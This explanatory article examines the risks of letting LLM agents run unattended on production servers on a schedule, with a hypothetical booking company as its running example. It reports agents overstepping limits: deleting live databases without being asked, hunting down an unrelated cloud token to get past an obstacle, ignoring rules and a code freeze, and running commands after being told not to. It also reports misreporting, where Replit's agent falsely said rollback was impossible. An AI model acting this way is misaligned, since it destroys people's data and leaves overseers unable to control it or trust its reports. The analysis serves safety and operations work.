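# Giving a language model write access to a production server on a schedule, without human review

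## What does it mean to run a language model on a production server on a schedule?

A language model takes in text and produces text, and cannot by itself change anything on a computer. Software companies therefore build programs that carry out what the model's output calls for, such as opening a file, running a test or restarting a service. Some operators install one of these programs on the machine that serves their customers and give it working passwords. A timer starts the program every night or every hour, and its commands take effect without anyone reading them first.

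An *agent* is a language model together with a program that carries out the actions the model chooses and returns the results to it. A *production server* is a machine that serves real users or holds the live copy of an organisation's data. Careful developers test changes on a separate machine first. *Write access* is the ability to change or delete files, data, settings or running services, not just read them. Most agents act through a *shell*, a text interface for giving commands to an operating system.

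In a *scheduled loop*, a timer repeatedly starts the agent with the same standing instruction. An *unattended run* is a run with no person present to approve, correct or stop the agent. A *permission prompt* is a request by the agent's program for a person to allow or refuse one action before the program carries it out. Scheduled runs are often unattended, but a run can be one without the other. If someone starts an agent by hand and then goes to lunch, the run is unattended but not scheduled, while a scheduled run may halt at a permission prompt until somebody answers it.

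### A hypothetical server

Take a hypothetical company with six employees that handles bookings for holiday cottages. Its website, files and database are all on one rented Linux server. Twice last winter the disk filled up after midnight, and because nobody works at night, the site took no bookings until the morning. The company now runs an agent at 02:00 each night with the instruction "check the logs, free disk space and fix failing jobs". It has switched off permission prompts because nobody would be awake to answer them.

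The agent works under an operating-system account from which it can reach the following:

- **Files.** The account can read, change and delete the website's code, its logs, its configuration and the documents that customers have uploaded.
- **A PostgreSQL database.** PostgreSQL is a common database program, and here it holds every booking and customer record. The account has the same database password as the website, so it can alter or delete any of them.
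- **A cloud token.** This is a string of characters that works as a password for the hosting provider's control interface. The company created it so that a script could copy backups to the provider's storage.
- **The open internet.** No rule limits outgoing connections, so the agent can download software, fetch web pages and send data to any address.

None of this is in the instruction. The agent has this access because of the account and credentials it runs with. Security engineers call such access ambient authority.

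### One run, step by step

At 02:00 the server's timer, usually a program called cron on Linux, starts the agent's program under that account. The program opens a session and sends the model the standing instruction, a description of the available tools (here a shell) and any background notes the company has stored. The model usually runs on its maker's computers, so this text leaves the server over the internet.

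By default, the session has no memory of the night before, so the wording of the instruction matters a lot. Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*, the manual for the Hermes agent's scheduler, gives "Check on that server issue" as an example of a bad instruction, because a fresh session has no record of which issue is meant. The good example specifies the server's address, the account to use, the service to check and the web page that should respond. The booking company's instruction is closer to the bad example.

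The model answers with a command, say `df -h`, which prints how full each disk is. The program extracts the command from the answer, compares it with any rules the operator has set, and passes it to the shell. The operating system runs it with the account's permissions, checking only whether the account may read or delete the file concerned, regardless of whether a model or a person wrote the command.

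The program sends the output back to the model as more text. Suppose it shows that the main disk is 96 per cent full. The model returns a second command, to list the largest directories, and the output shows 40 gigabytes in one named `export_old`. The third command might look inside that directory or delete it. The program executes either command and sends back the output, repeating the cycle until the model returns an answer with no command in it. The model could therefore delete `export_old` based on its interpretation of the name, without anyone at the company having decided that the directory was dispensable. An agent running in the same kind of cycle deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS in 2026, though a person had started that session.

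When the model stops, the program delivers the model's final message and schedules the next run. The operator chooses where the message goes. OpenClaw is another agent that people install on their own machines, and its *Automations* lists three options: a chat channel, a webhook (an address where another program receives messages), or no delivery.

The status a scheduler records is weak evidence of what the agent did. Anthropic's Claude Code marks a scheduled cloud run as succeeded if the session ended without a reported failure, and Anthropic directs users to the transcript to check whether the agent did the work. According to Nous Research, Hermes automatically counts a crash, a timeout or an unreachable model as a failure, but if the run finishes without the work getting done, the agent has to put a failure marker on the first line of its own answer. So if the agent wrongly classes a repair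 as done, the run is recorded as a success.

### What current products offer

Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* compares Claude Code's three schedulers. Cloud tasks run on Anthropic's machines. Desktop tasks, which Anthropic documents separately, run on the user's own computer. The command `/loop` repeats an instruction inside a session that the user keeps open. Hermes and OpenClaw each have a scheduler inside a background service called the gateway, and OpenClaw's *How automations work* describes the OpenClaw version. OpenAI's *Automations* is the manual for the equivalent feature in the app for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

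| Scheduler | Where the agent runs | After a restart or a missed start |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Anthropic: cloud task | Anthropic's cloud, or the customer's own hosting environment | The schedule continues even when the user's computer is off |
| Anthropic: desktop task | The user's computer, while the app is open and the computer awake | The schedule survives; one catch-up run replaces all starts missed in the last seven days |
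| Anthropic: `/loop` | The user's computer, inside an open session | Fixed-interval tasks return when the user resumes the session; they expire after seven days |
| Nous Research: Hermes | The operator's machine, inside the gateway | Jobs survive a reboot; an interrupted run stays interrupted, and missed starts lead to one catch-up run by default |
| OpenClaw | The operator's machine, inside the gateway | Schedules and run history survive in a database |
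| OpenAI: Codex automation | The user's computer, with the project on its disk | Project automations need the app to be running again |

These arrangements differ in how directly the agent can reach a production server. A Claude Code cloud task starts on an Anthropic machine with a fresh copy of the user's code. By default, it can connect only to a fixed list of addresses, mainly software registries, cloud providers' interfaces and common development sites. The operator has to add the company's own server to that list before the task can reach it directly. A task can also act on production indirectly. If it holds a cloud token, it can use the cloud provider's interface, which is already on the list. It can also act through connectors, which are links to outside services such as Slack or an issue tracker. Anthropic includes all of the user's connectors in a new task unless the user removes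 them.

Hermes can run on the server itself. Nous Research supplies a command that installs the gateway as a system service that starts with the machine, and describes this option as the one for servers. Codex can also run on the server through its command-line version. *Codex Automations as Lightweight CI* (Vaughan, 2026), an article on an independent blog, describes a command, `codex exec`, that runs a single session to completion without approval prompts and then exits. The server's own timer can start this command like any other program.

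The makers part company over what should happen when a scheduled agent comes to an action that needs approval.

Scheduled tasks on Anthropic's cloud can now stop for human approval during a run, which an earlier manual, *Automate work with routines*, ruled out. (The comparison table in *Run prompts on a schedule* still describes the earlier behavior.) Under the current manual, a new cloud session normally starts in "auto mode", in which a second model, a classifier, allows or blocks the actions that would otherwise wait for a person. A permission prompt appears when an action matches a rule telling the program to ask, or after a long enough series of blocked actions, and the run then waits until somebody opens it and answers. Anthropic also specifies that the stored instruction cannot count as approval for anything the agent does during the run, so writing "you may delete old files" into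 a cloud task does not answer a later prompt in advance.

Desktop tasks and OpenClaw also wait for approval, but both let the user approve later runs in advance. Anthropic advises people to run a new desktop task once by hand, watch for prompts and choose "always allow" for each, so that later runs skip most of them. In OpenClaw, choosing "Always allow" creates a standing grant, limited in scope, that covers later runs, according to its notes on command payloads. In both products, approval that someone gave while looking at one particular command carries over to runs that nobody is watching. A `/loop` task inherits the permission settings of its session.

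According to Nous Research's *Security*, Hermes by default returns an error when a scheduled job triggers an approval prompt for a dangerous command, and the agent must look for another way to do its task. Commands that need approval include deleting a directory and its contents, stopping or restarting a service, and removing a database table. This default is cautious, but it also blocks common ways to free disk space and fix failed jobs, so an operator with the booking company's instruction has a reason to loosen it almost at once. The operator can permanently allow certain commands, including in scheduled jobs, or approve everything in scheduled runs except commands the operator has banned and a short built-in list of catastrophic ones, such as wiping the whole file system. Hermes also skips these checks when the agent works inside a container, an isolated environment on the host machine,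 because Nous Research treats the container as the safety boundary.

In Codex the question usually does not arise. Where an organisation's policy permits it, automations run with approvals set to "never", and the sandbox (the environment that limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach) determines the outcome. OpenAI describes three modes:

- In read-only mode, an attempt to change a file or use the network fails.
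- In workspace-write mode, the agent can change files inside its project, and attempts to go further fail unless the operator has allowed the command.
- With full access, the agent may change files, run commands and use the network without asking, which OpenAI describes as an elevated risk.

In *Codex CLI Automations and Scheduled Tasks*, Vaughan (2026) calls running without confirmation "powerful and dangerous" and recommends workspace-write mode with a short list of permitted commands. By contrast, the hypothetical booking company's agent has full access to a live server and never asks for confirmation.

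### Why operators do it

Administrators were running maintenance at night long before language models existed, because few customers are around to notice a slow server. Ordinary scripts do most of that work, but a script can handle only the faults its author foresaw. An agent can take an error message that nobody at the company has seen before, look up its meaning and try the likely repair. Without an agent, a fault at 02:00 in a business with nobody on call waits until someone gets up. A schedule also makes routine checks more regular, since a small team that means to read its logs every week often won't, while a scheduled agent will start each week regardless. OpenAI's *Automations* (2026) makes a similar case for scheduling. It describes an agent that returns at the set time, does the work and presents the result for review, and its examples include cleaning up a weekly data export.

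The makers' other suggestions are mostly modest. Nous Research's *Automation Blueprints* includes a daily scan of a project's software components for known security holes, and the Hermes manual includes a server check that runs every two hours. Anthropic recommends cloud tasks for work that is unattended, repeatable and tied to a clear outcome. One of its examples tests each new version of a product after release, searches the error logs and posts a verdict to the team's channel. Another investigates an alert and drafts a code change for the engineer on duty to review. All six of Anthropic's examples end in a message, a label, a comment or a proposed code change, and none has the agent alter a running server. The booking company has gone well beyond that, as does anyone who asks an unattended agent to repair production directly.

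Some scheduled chores don't need a model. Both Hermes and OpenClaw can run a plain script on a timer, and Nous Research recommends this for memory alarms, disk alarms and similar checks where the script alone determines the message. Hermes can also run a script first and start the agent only if something has changed, which avoids paying for a model call when nothing has. The booking company could use scripts for two of its three chores, since a few lines of code can search a log for errors and delete logs older than a month. A model would help most with fixing failing jobs, because the cause varies from night to night. That chore also needs the widest write access, since nobody can list in advance which files, services or database tables a repair will affect.

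## Why do agents run destructive commands that nobody asked for?

In the two best-documented accidents, an agent doing ordinary development work deleted a live database, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. A person had started both sessions, so neither accident shows a scheduled loop going wrong. But both agents worked in the same cycle of commands and output as the booking company's agent.

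### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. Its data was on storage rented from Railway, a cloud hosting company. The founder of PocketOS described the events in a long post (Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and a Railway employee gave the company's side (Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The two accounts agree on most of the chain:

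1. **The obstacle.** The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a password or key was not the one a service expected.
2. **The choice to delete.** The agent set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is a unit of disk storage at Railway.
3. **The token.** The agent needed a credential to do this, and found a Railway token in a file that had nothing to do with its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account.
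4. **The interface.** The agent sent Railway a single web request with the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. Railway's programming interface (API) carried it out at once. If a person had clicked the same deletion in Railway's dashboard, it would have waited 48 hours.
5. **The backups.** Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups too, and they disappeared along with the data.

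Crane said the deletion took nine seconds. The newest backup he could find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, but the firms no longer had records of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms, which were his customers, rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

A different outcome at any of the last four steps would have prevented the loss or made it easy to reverse. The token and the interface explain why the deletion succeeded but not why the agent attempted it. ServiceNow, which sells software for controlling agents, therefore goes too far in *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* when it concludes that the architecture was to blame and that the model "didn't fail".

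Press reports disagree on several points, most of which the two first-hand accounts can settle.

The deletion took place on Friday 24 April. Crane wrote on Saturday the 25th that it happened "yesterday afternoon", which he called a Friday, and he gave 23 April as the day before. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such events, give the same date. Leib (2026), in the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, implies that it happened on the 25th.

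Accounts also differ on whether the agent was working in staging or production. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure instead of in a test environment. Crane says the work was in staging. Both accounts are partly right, because the agent's task concerned staging but its token gave it access to production. Abdelwahab confirms that the deleted volume was a production volume.

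Sources disagree most about how much data PocketOS lost. Railway, its hosting company, recovered the database. Crane said so publicly, and Leib quotes him saying that Railway's chief executive got the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Abdelwahab says that PocketOS has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full". But Crane wrote his post while the data was still missing, and reports based on it describe three months of lost reservations. OECD's machine-generated summary, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, records "significant data loss" and doesn't mention a recovery. Abdelwahab also explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another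 site. Until the restoration, PocketOS had no recent copy it could reach.

It is less clear whether anybody was watching. ServiceNow's *Did you know Jer from PocketOS came to K26?*, a promotional post for an interview, describes Crane as "watching" the agent delete the database. Crane's own account doesn't mention anyone being at the screen during those nine seconds. But the agent didn't ask for permission, and stopping it after the request had reached Railway would have changed nothing.

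### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin is a technology investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an app on Replit, a platform whose agent writes and runs code from a user's plain-language description of the result. According to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* (2025), the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

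Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is to change the system. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* reports that the agent was given eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept making changes, and at some point deleted a database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr, the biggest problem was that the test and live versions of the app used the same database, when the team had assumed that the test version had its own data.

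Lemkin ran these sessions himself, for more than 100 hours by SaaStr's count, giving instructions and reading replies. But he was not approving each database command, and Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that he discovered the deletion on the ninth day, after it had happened.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible because the agent had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked, according to his posts reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025). The Stack notes that Replit's introductory documentation described the feature and said it covered database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on the subject.

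The Stack is skeptical of the episode. It notes that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and it doubts that "production" is the right word for a project this new. The missing record matters more, because without it nobody outside can tell what the agent was trying to do when it ran the deletion. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent had deleted data from the production database while working in development, and that this "should never be possible", according to Fortune.

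### From an ordinary task to a deletion

Several different faults can turn ordinary work into a deletion, and they often occur together.

One reason is that an agent can mistake which environment is live. A person at PocketOS knows that the production database keeps the business running, but the model has only the text in front of it. The request to Railway identified the volume by a string beginning `3d2c42fb`, which doesn't indicate whether the volume belongs to staging or production. The agent later said it had assumed that a deletion from staging would affect only staging. If that is accurate, it misunderstood how Railway separates environments, though it may simply have picked the wrong volume. Identifying the environment correctly would not have helped Replit's agent, because any change to the test data also changed the live data. The booking company is in the same position, with one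 server and no test copy.

Agents also run destructive commands because they treat an obstacle as something to remove. A mismatched credential is a reason to stop and ask which one is right. But developers often fix this sort of fault by deleting the faulty part and creating it again, which is reasonable in a test environment with nothing valuable in it. ServiceNow quotes an online commenter who describes agents as resourceful in finding ways to "start from clean-slate". The design of the cycle makes this more likely. After a failed command, the model can either try another command or ask the user a question, and nothing in the program favours asking unless the operator has built in a stopping rule. At PocketOS the lack of a suitable credential was a second obstacle, and the agent got past it by searching for one.

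Vague instructions are another cause. Crane's post lists an earlier incident in which a Cursor user asked for help finding duplicate articles and the agent deleted a dissertation, the operating system, applications and personal data. Crane gives no further details, though the user was evidently present. "Find duplicates", "clean up" and "free disk space" all describe a result without listing what the agent may delete to achieve it. On the booking company's server, deleting either old logs or customers' uploaded documents would bring the disk below its limit, and a check that measures only free space would count both as a success.

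Some commands do more than their wording suggests. At Railway, `volumeDelete` deleted the volume and also put the backups out of the customer's reach. Similarly, a command to delete a folder can delete files stored elsewhere. On Windows, this can happen through a *junction*, an entry that looks like an ordinary folder but redirects to a folder somewhere else on the machine. Developers' tools create junctions so that several projects can share one set of files. For example, `C:\temp\build` might contain a junction named `data` that leads to `D:\customers`. A program deleting `build` and its contents removes only the link if it recognizes the junction. If it treats the junction as a normal folder, it goes inside and deletes the customer files, although the command mentioned only `C:\temp\build`.

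Linux has a close equivalent. A *bind mount* makes one directory appear inside another, and by default `rm -r`, the standard command for deleting a directory tree, also deletes the files in the mounted directory. If someone at the booking company had once mounted the customer uploads inside `export_old`, an agent could correctly judge the old export dispensable, delete `export_old`, and destroy the live uploads with it. An experienced administrator can make this mistake too, but may remember setting up the mount. An agent in a fresh session will know about the mount only if it is recorded in the stored notes or the agent checks.

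An agent can also make the damage worse after its first mistake. Abdelwahab argues that a person who notices an error stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and sometimes adds to the harm. This is a hosting company's impression, not a measurement, and people also make outages worse. The Replit case offers some support, since the false statement about rollback could have led Lemkin to lose his data a second time. Vanlightly's *Remediation* discusses that case and another in which Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works through the shell, deleted the files of a user who was trying it out.

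### Instructions and enforced limits

Both agents broke written rules. Crane's project file emphatically banned guessing. His agent also quoted a rule against destructive commands that the user had not explicitly requested, and Crane says this rule matches Cursor's standard instructions and his own project rules. Lemkin had warned his agent eleven times.

A rule of this kind is an *instruction*. The program includes it in the text that the model receives, along with the task, the earlier commands and their output. It changes how likely the model is to give each answer, but it can't block a command the model has produced. An *enforced limit* works outside the model. If an account doesn't have permission to delete a table, the database rejects the command, whatever the model has read or written.

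The request that deleted PocketOS's data passed through several programs, each of which could have refused it. The model wrote a command that used `curl`, an ordinary tool for sending web requests. Cursor's program ran it. Railway checked the token, found it valid and deleted the volume. None of these programs checked whether the user had asked for a deletion. Railway did have an enforced limit, the 48-hour delay, but had built it into the dashboard and not into this part of the API. (Railway has since added the delay there too.)

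The wording of the rule may also have mattered. The version the agent quoted bans "destructive/irreversible git commands" and gives two examples. Git is a program that stores the history of a project's files, so a request to a hosting company is not a git command. Any colleague of Crane's would have understood that the rule was meant more broadly, and ServiceNow, which filmed Crane going through his rules file, describes a general ban on destructive commands. But a rule written to prevent one kind of accident may not cover another, and nobody can list every destructive operation in every outside service.

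Enforced limits can fail too. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands capable of destroying a production environment, but they did not stop this one. Cursor had made no public statement about the case when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, so the reason is unknown. A filter looking for dangerous command names may have let `curl` through, because the destructive part was in the data that `curl` sent. Crane also describes a December 2025 case in Cursor's Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. A user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the message and then ran more commands, and a Cursor employee later admitted to a critical bug in how the program enforced the mode.

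After the Replit accident, Masad announced several changes, including improvements to the rollback system. Replit also began separating development databases from production databases automatically, and started work on a mode that limits the agent to discussion and planning. SaaStr thinks separating the databases directly addresses the deletion, since an agent restricted to the development database can't reach live records. It doubts that the planning mode is a real code freeze.

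Written rules can still reduce the number of destructive commands that an agent attempts. These cases can't show how often such rules work, because an agent that obeys a rule and leaves a database alone produces no news story. ServiceNow calls a prompt "a suggestion" and an engineering control "a wall". The Plan Mode bug shows that "a wall" is too generous, but an operator who needs a particular command never to succeed still has to make a program other than the agent block it.

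### Why an agent's "confession" is weak evidence

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed instead of verifying, had run a destructive action without being asked, and had violated every principle it had been given. That reply became the most quoted part of the story. Replit's agent similarly told Lemkin that it had "panicked instead of thinking".

When a user asks an agent why it ran a destructive command, the program sends the model the question along with whatever record of the session is available, and the model produces a plausible answer from that record. The model has no log of the internal computation that led to the command, so its answer is not a memory of the event, even if it reads like one. If the record shows a deletion, a rule against it and an angry user, an articulate apology is a likely response whether or not the stated reasons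 had anything to do with the deletion.

ServiceNow's interviewer asked Crane whether the explanation came from the original session or a new one. This matters because in the original session the model could draw on the commands, their output and its own earlier messages, while in a new session it would have only what the user supplied. In both cases, the explanation would come after the commands had run.

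The wording of a question also affects the answer. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" His question already included the deletion, the lack of permission and the freeze, so the agent's confirmation of all three added very little to what he knew. The agent later rated the disaster at 95 out of 100 when prompted to score itself.

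Replit's agent wrongly said that it had destroyed all versions of the database. It also said that it had "destroyed months of work", although Lemkin had been building the app for nine days. Some of the records may have taken longer to collect, but the phrase is also common in such apologies. Lemkin told Fortune that he would no longer rely on the agent's word about a deletion and would have challenged it.

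Parts of the agent's confession in the PocketOS case can be checked against other sources. Railway's statement confirms the deletion, Crane confirms that nobody asked for it, and the rules file can show what the rules were. Only the confession gives a reason for the deletion, which is that the agent guessed it would stay within staging. This is a reasonable hypothesis, and an investigator should test it against the session log. It becomes much stronger if the agent wrote before the deletion that it was about to remove a staging volume. Such a message may still leave out some of what led the model to its choice, but neither the outcome nor an angry question could have shaped it.

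The same caution applies to reports that present an agent's explanation as a finding. According to SaaStr's account, the agent "panicked", which is the agent's own word, after seeing empty database queries and then ran the destructive commands. An operator who accepts panic as the cause might spend time writing calmer instructions, even though the shared database would have exposed the live records to any mistaken command.

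### Why these cases give no failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of destructive runs and the total number of runs. Press reports describe a few destructive runs but don't give the total. Two publicized deletions would be alarming if agents had worked on live databases a thousand times, but reassuring if the total were a hundred million.

The count of failures is also unreliable because it depends on who publicizes them. Crane, a founder, posted about his loss on X, and Leib reports that the post drew more than 6.8 million views. Lemkin was already publishing a daily account of his experiment. A company has little reason to disclose a loss if it quietly restored the data, and it has a reason to hide one that angered its customers. Vanlightly notes that the user who lost files to Gemini CLI has since deleted the post about it. Collecting press stories doesn't solve the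 problem. The AI Incident Database lists five reports for the Replit deletion and three for PocketOS, but these figures count press coverage of only two events.

The cases also give no basis for comparing models. All the models named in the PocketOS and Replit reports are Anthropic's, which might mean that they are more prone to deletions or only that many developers use them. Crane stresses that he was using the most capable and expensive model available, to answer critics who would have told him to buy a better one. His case shows that a leading model of early 2026 could make an unrequested deletion, but not whether a weaker model would have done so more often.

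A controlled test can provide both numbers. The tester gives an agent the same task many times in a disposable copy of a system, with an obstacle in its way and perhaps a powerful token in an unrelated file, and counts the runs in which it deletes something outside the task. The result applies to that model, those instructions and that obstacle. When Crane first reported the deletion, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that it should not be possible and added, "We have evals for this", meaning tests of this kind. Abdelwahab describes such tests for Railway's built-in agent. PocketOS was using Cursor's agent, which reached Railway by a different route, so good results for one agent are weak evidence about the other.

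An operator's own experience is also less informative than it seems. Suppose the booking company's agent has run for 60 nights without deleting anything it shouldn't. If every night has the same independent chance *p* of a destructive error, the chance of 60 clean nights is (1 − *p*)<sup>60</sup>, which stays above 5 per cent for any *p* up to about 0.049. At the usual 95 per cent standard, two clean months therefore cannot rule out an error rate of almost one night in twenty. To rule out a rate above one in a thousand, the company would need about 3,000 clean nights, or a little over eight years.

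Even this calculation makes the agent look safer than it is. On most nights the disk has room and every job has run, so the agent reads a few logs and stops. Most of the risk comes on the few nights when a repair fails and the model has to choose what to try next, and 60 quiet nights may include none of those.

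## What does running on a schedule add to the risk?

Running an agent on a schedule repeats the accident risk of a single manual run every night, usually with nobody watching. It also adds new ways to fail, because a run can start at the wrong hour, interfere with another run, or continue from something an earlier run left half done.

### The arithmetic of repeated runs

If each run has the same independent chance *p* of doing serious damage, *n* runs in a row all pass without it with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one damaging run is therefore

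1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The accidents at PocketOS and Replit don't show how large *p*, the chance that a single run does serious damage, is, so the 1 in 1,000 used here is only an assumption. At that rate, a nightly job, which runs 365 times a year, has about a 31 per cent chance of doing serious damage within a year. An hourly job runs 8,760 times a year, which raises the chance to about 99.98 per cent.

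To keep a nightly job's risk below 1 per cent a year, an operator needs *p* to be below about 1 in 36,000. Showing this from the job's own record is nearly impossible. After *n* runs without a failure, the highest *p* consistent with the record at 95 per cent confidence satisfies (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

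To bring 3/*n* down to 1 in 36,000, the booking company would need about 109,000 clean nightly runs, which would take 300 years. An hourly job would take just as long, because it has 24 times as many chances to do damage in a year, so its *p* has to be 24 times smaller to keep the yearly risk the same.

### Why the runs are not independent

The formula assumes that every night carries the same risk, independent of the other nights. On a real server the nights have a lot in common, which can make the true risk higher or lower than the formula predicts.

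Some servers are riskier than others. Suppose one company in ten has its customer uploads mounted inside a folder that the agent is likely to delete, and so runs a 1 in 100 chance of damage each night, while the other nine run no risk. The average nightly risk is still 1 in 1,000. But a company picked at random now has about a 10 per cent chance of an accident within the year, not 31 per cent, because all the accidents happen at the company with the risky mount, which has a 97 per cent chance of at least one. The formula overstates the risk for companies in general and greatly understates it for that company, and no company knows in advance whether it is the one at risk.

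The risk also changes over time. Repairs after a near miss lower it, while a fuller disk, leftover files and misleading notes raise it. A change of model can raise it too. According to Nous Research, a Hermes job without a fixed model runs on whatever model the operator has currently selected for the main agent or for scheduled jobs in general. Someone who switches models for daytime chat may therefore also change the model that runs the nightly job, and earlier nights without incident are then weak evidence about how the new model will behave.

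Successive runs of the same agent can share the same problems. In *ReLiveGym*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) ran agents through simulated weeks of real news, market data and social-media posts. The tasks included sending a daily digest or an alert, but none involved maintaining a server. Poor strategies from the first days often lasted to the end, and one agent on a timer did nothing each time it started. Another agent, which set its own pauses, worked normally for a week and then slept for three. For every task, results varied more between repeated trials of the same model and set-up than between different models or set-ups. Watching one agent run daily for a month therefore gives an operator something closer to one observation than to 30 independent ones.

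In that experiment, timed starts gave better results on two tasks that required using websites, where agents that chose their own pauses sometimes skipped whole days. Timed starts gave worse results on a forecasting task. The agents started more often, and each time they tended to move their predictions closer to a confident yes or no. A server setting could drift in a similar way if an agent adjusts it a little every night.

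### Runs that start late or collide

A scheduler that misses a run either skips it or starts it late. Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Code Desktop* warns that a task set for 9 a.m. might run at 11 p.m. if the computer was asleep all day. On the booking company's server, a 02:00 clean-up that starts at 10:00 could restart the database while customers are paying.

Anthropic suggests putting a time limit in the prompt, such as telling the agent to skip the review after 5 p.m., but the agent may not follow that instruction. The scheduler can enforce the limit instead. By default, Hermes starts a missed nightly run only within two hours of its scheduled time, and the operator can set this window to zero. With ordinary cron, a short script could check the time before starting the agent.

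Cron also starts each run at its appointed time whether or not the last one has finished. This rarely matters for a nightly job. But suppose the booking company has had more trouble with its disk and now runs the agent every hour:

1. **02:00.** The agent finds 12 gigabytes of customer documents in a folder named `uploads_2025`. It gives the command `tar cJf uploads_2025.tar.xz uploads_2025 && rm -r uploads_2025`, which packs the folder into a compressed archive and then deletes the originals if the packing succeeded. This type of compression is slow, and the packing takes 80 minutes.
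2. **03:00.** The timer starts a second run, whose session has no record of the first. The disk is fuller than before, because the growing archive takes up space while the originals are still there. The agent finds a large, incomplete archive, takes it for the remains of a failed job and deletes it.
3. **03:20.** On Linux, deleting a file removes its name, but a program that already has the file open can go on writing to it. The first run's `tar` therefore meets no error and finishes normally. Linux then discards the nameless archive.
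4. **A moment later.** The second half of the first command deletes the originals.

The customer documents are gone. Each run took a defensible step, and neither received an error message.

The usual remedy is a *lock*, a marker that a run holds until it ends and that stops another run from starting. The standard Linux command `flock` does this, and the lock disappears if the run crashes. Hermes uses a file lock so that two passes of its scheduler can't both start the same jobs. In a `/loop` session, according to Anthropic, a task that comes due while the agent is busy waits until the current turn ends, then runs once, no matter how many starts it missed.

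A lock only works against programs that check for it, so the company's backup script or an employee working late could still interfere with the agent's work. Splitting the command in two and listing the archive's contents before deleting anything would also have helped, because the archive no longer existed by then and the listing would have failed.

### Repairs that happen twice

A nightly agent told to fix failing jobs will keep finding unfinished work and retrying it. Retrying is safe for an *idempotent* job, which leaves the same state whether it runs once or several times, but many jobs are not idempotent.

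Suppose the booking company has a script that raises next season's prices by 5 per cent. It updates 120 cottages one at a time, saving each new price before moving to the next. One evening the disk fills up and the script stops after 60 cottages. At 02:00 the agent frees some space, finds the failed job and runs it again from the beginning. The job succeeds, and the agent truthfully reports that it has fixed it. But the first 60 prices have now gone up twice, by 10.25 per cent in total. If the script's last step were an email that failed every night, the agent might repeat the whole job each time, and after seven complete runs prices would be 41 per cent higher.

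An idempotent version of the script would calculate each new price from this season's price, which doesn't change, so a second run would write the same number. Or it could record, in the same database transaction as the price change, that a cottage has had its increase, and skip that cottage next time.

Actions on outside services are harder to repeat safely, because a request can time out after it has taken effect. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on simulated services for billing, email, software deployment and similar work. The tasks were single sessions, not scheduled jobs, and Li usually told the agents to do everything exactly once. When an action had gone through but its confirmation was lost, the strongest models nearly always checked before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5 per cent of trials, compared with 18 per cent for weaker models.

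Checking whether the first request had taken effect could not help when that request was still on its way. The agent checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then both took effect. This happened in 56 per cent of the strongest models' trials. Li proves that checking cannot solve the problem unless the agent knows the longest time a request may take to arrive, because a slow request looks exactly like a lost one until it arrives.

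The remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label that the caller attaches to a request. If a service has already acted on a request with that label, it returns the earlier result instead of acting again. When every service in Li's simulation accepted such keys, the rate of duplicates fell from 28 to 4 per cent. In every remaining case, the agent had sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key when it retried.

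A schedule makes it more likely that a retry will have a different key from the original request. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a block of time. If the block is one day, a retry in the next night's run has a different key, and a service would treat it as a new request. A key made from the booking number and the reason for a refund would stay the same on any night.

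Schedulers can limit their own retries to runs that cannot have changed anything. Hermes, for example, automatically repeats a run only if it failed before reaching the model. Nous Research notes, however, that its records don't guarantee that each change happens exactly once.

Sometimes the work succeeds and only the report fails, which can also lead to a harmful repeat. In *Why AI Cron Jobs Need Exact-Exec Drivers Instead of Freeform Agent Prompts*, Cai (2026) describes seeing this with scheduled OpenClaw agents. A maintenance command would finish properly, but the agent running it would time out or return an empty answer, and the scheduler would raise an alarm. Cai now has a fixed script run the command, write its results to a file and signal success only when the file exists. The agent passes on the contents without rewording them. This lets an operator see whether the work happened before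 deciding to run it again. The post is one practitioner's account and includes no counts.

### Notes that mislead the next run

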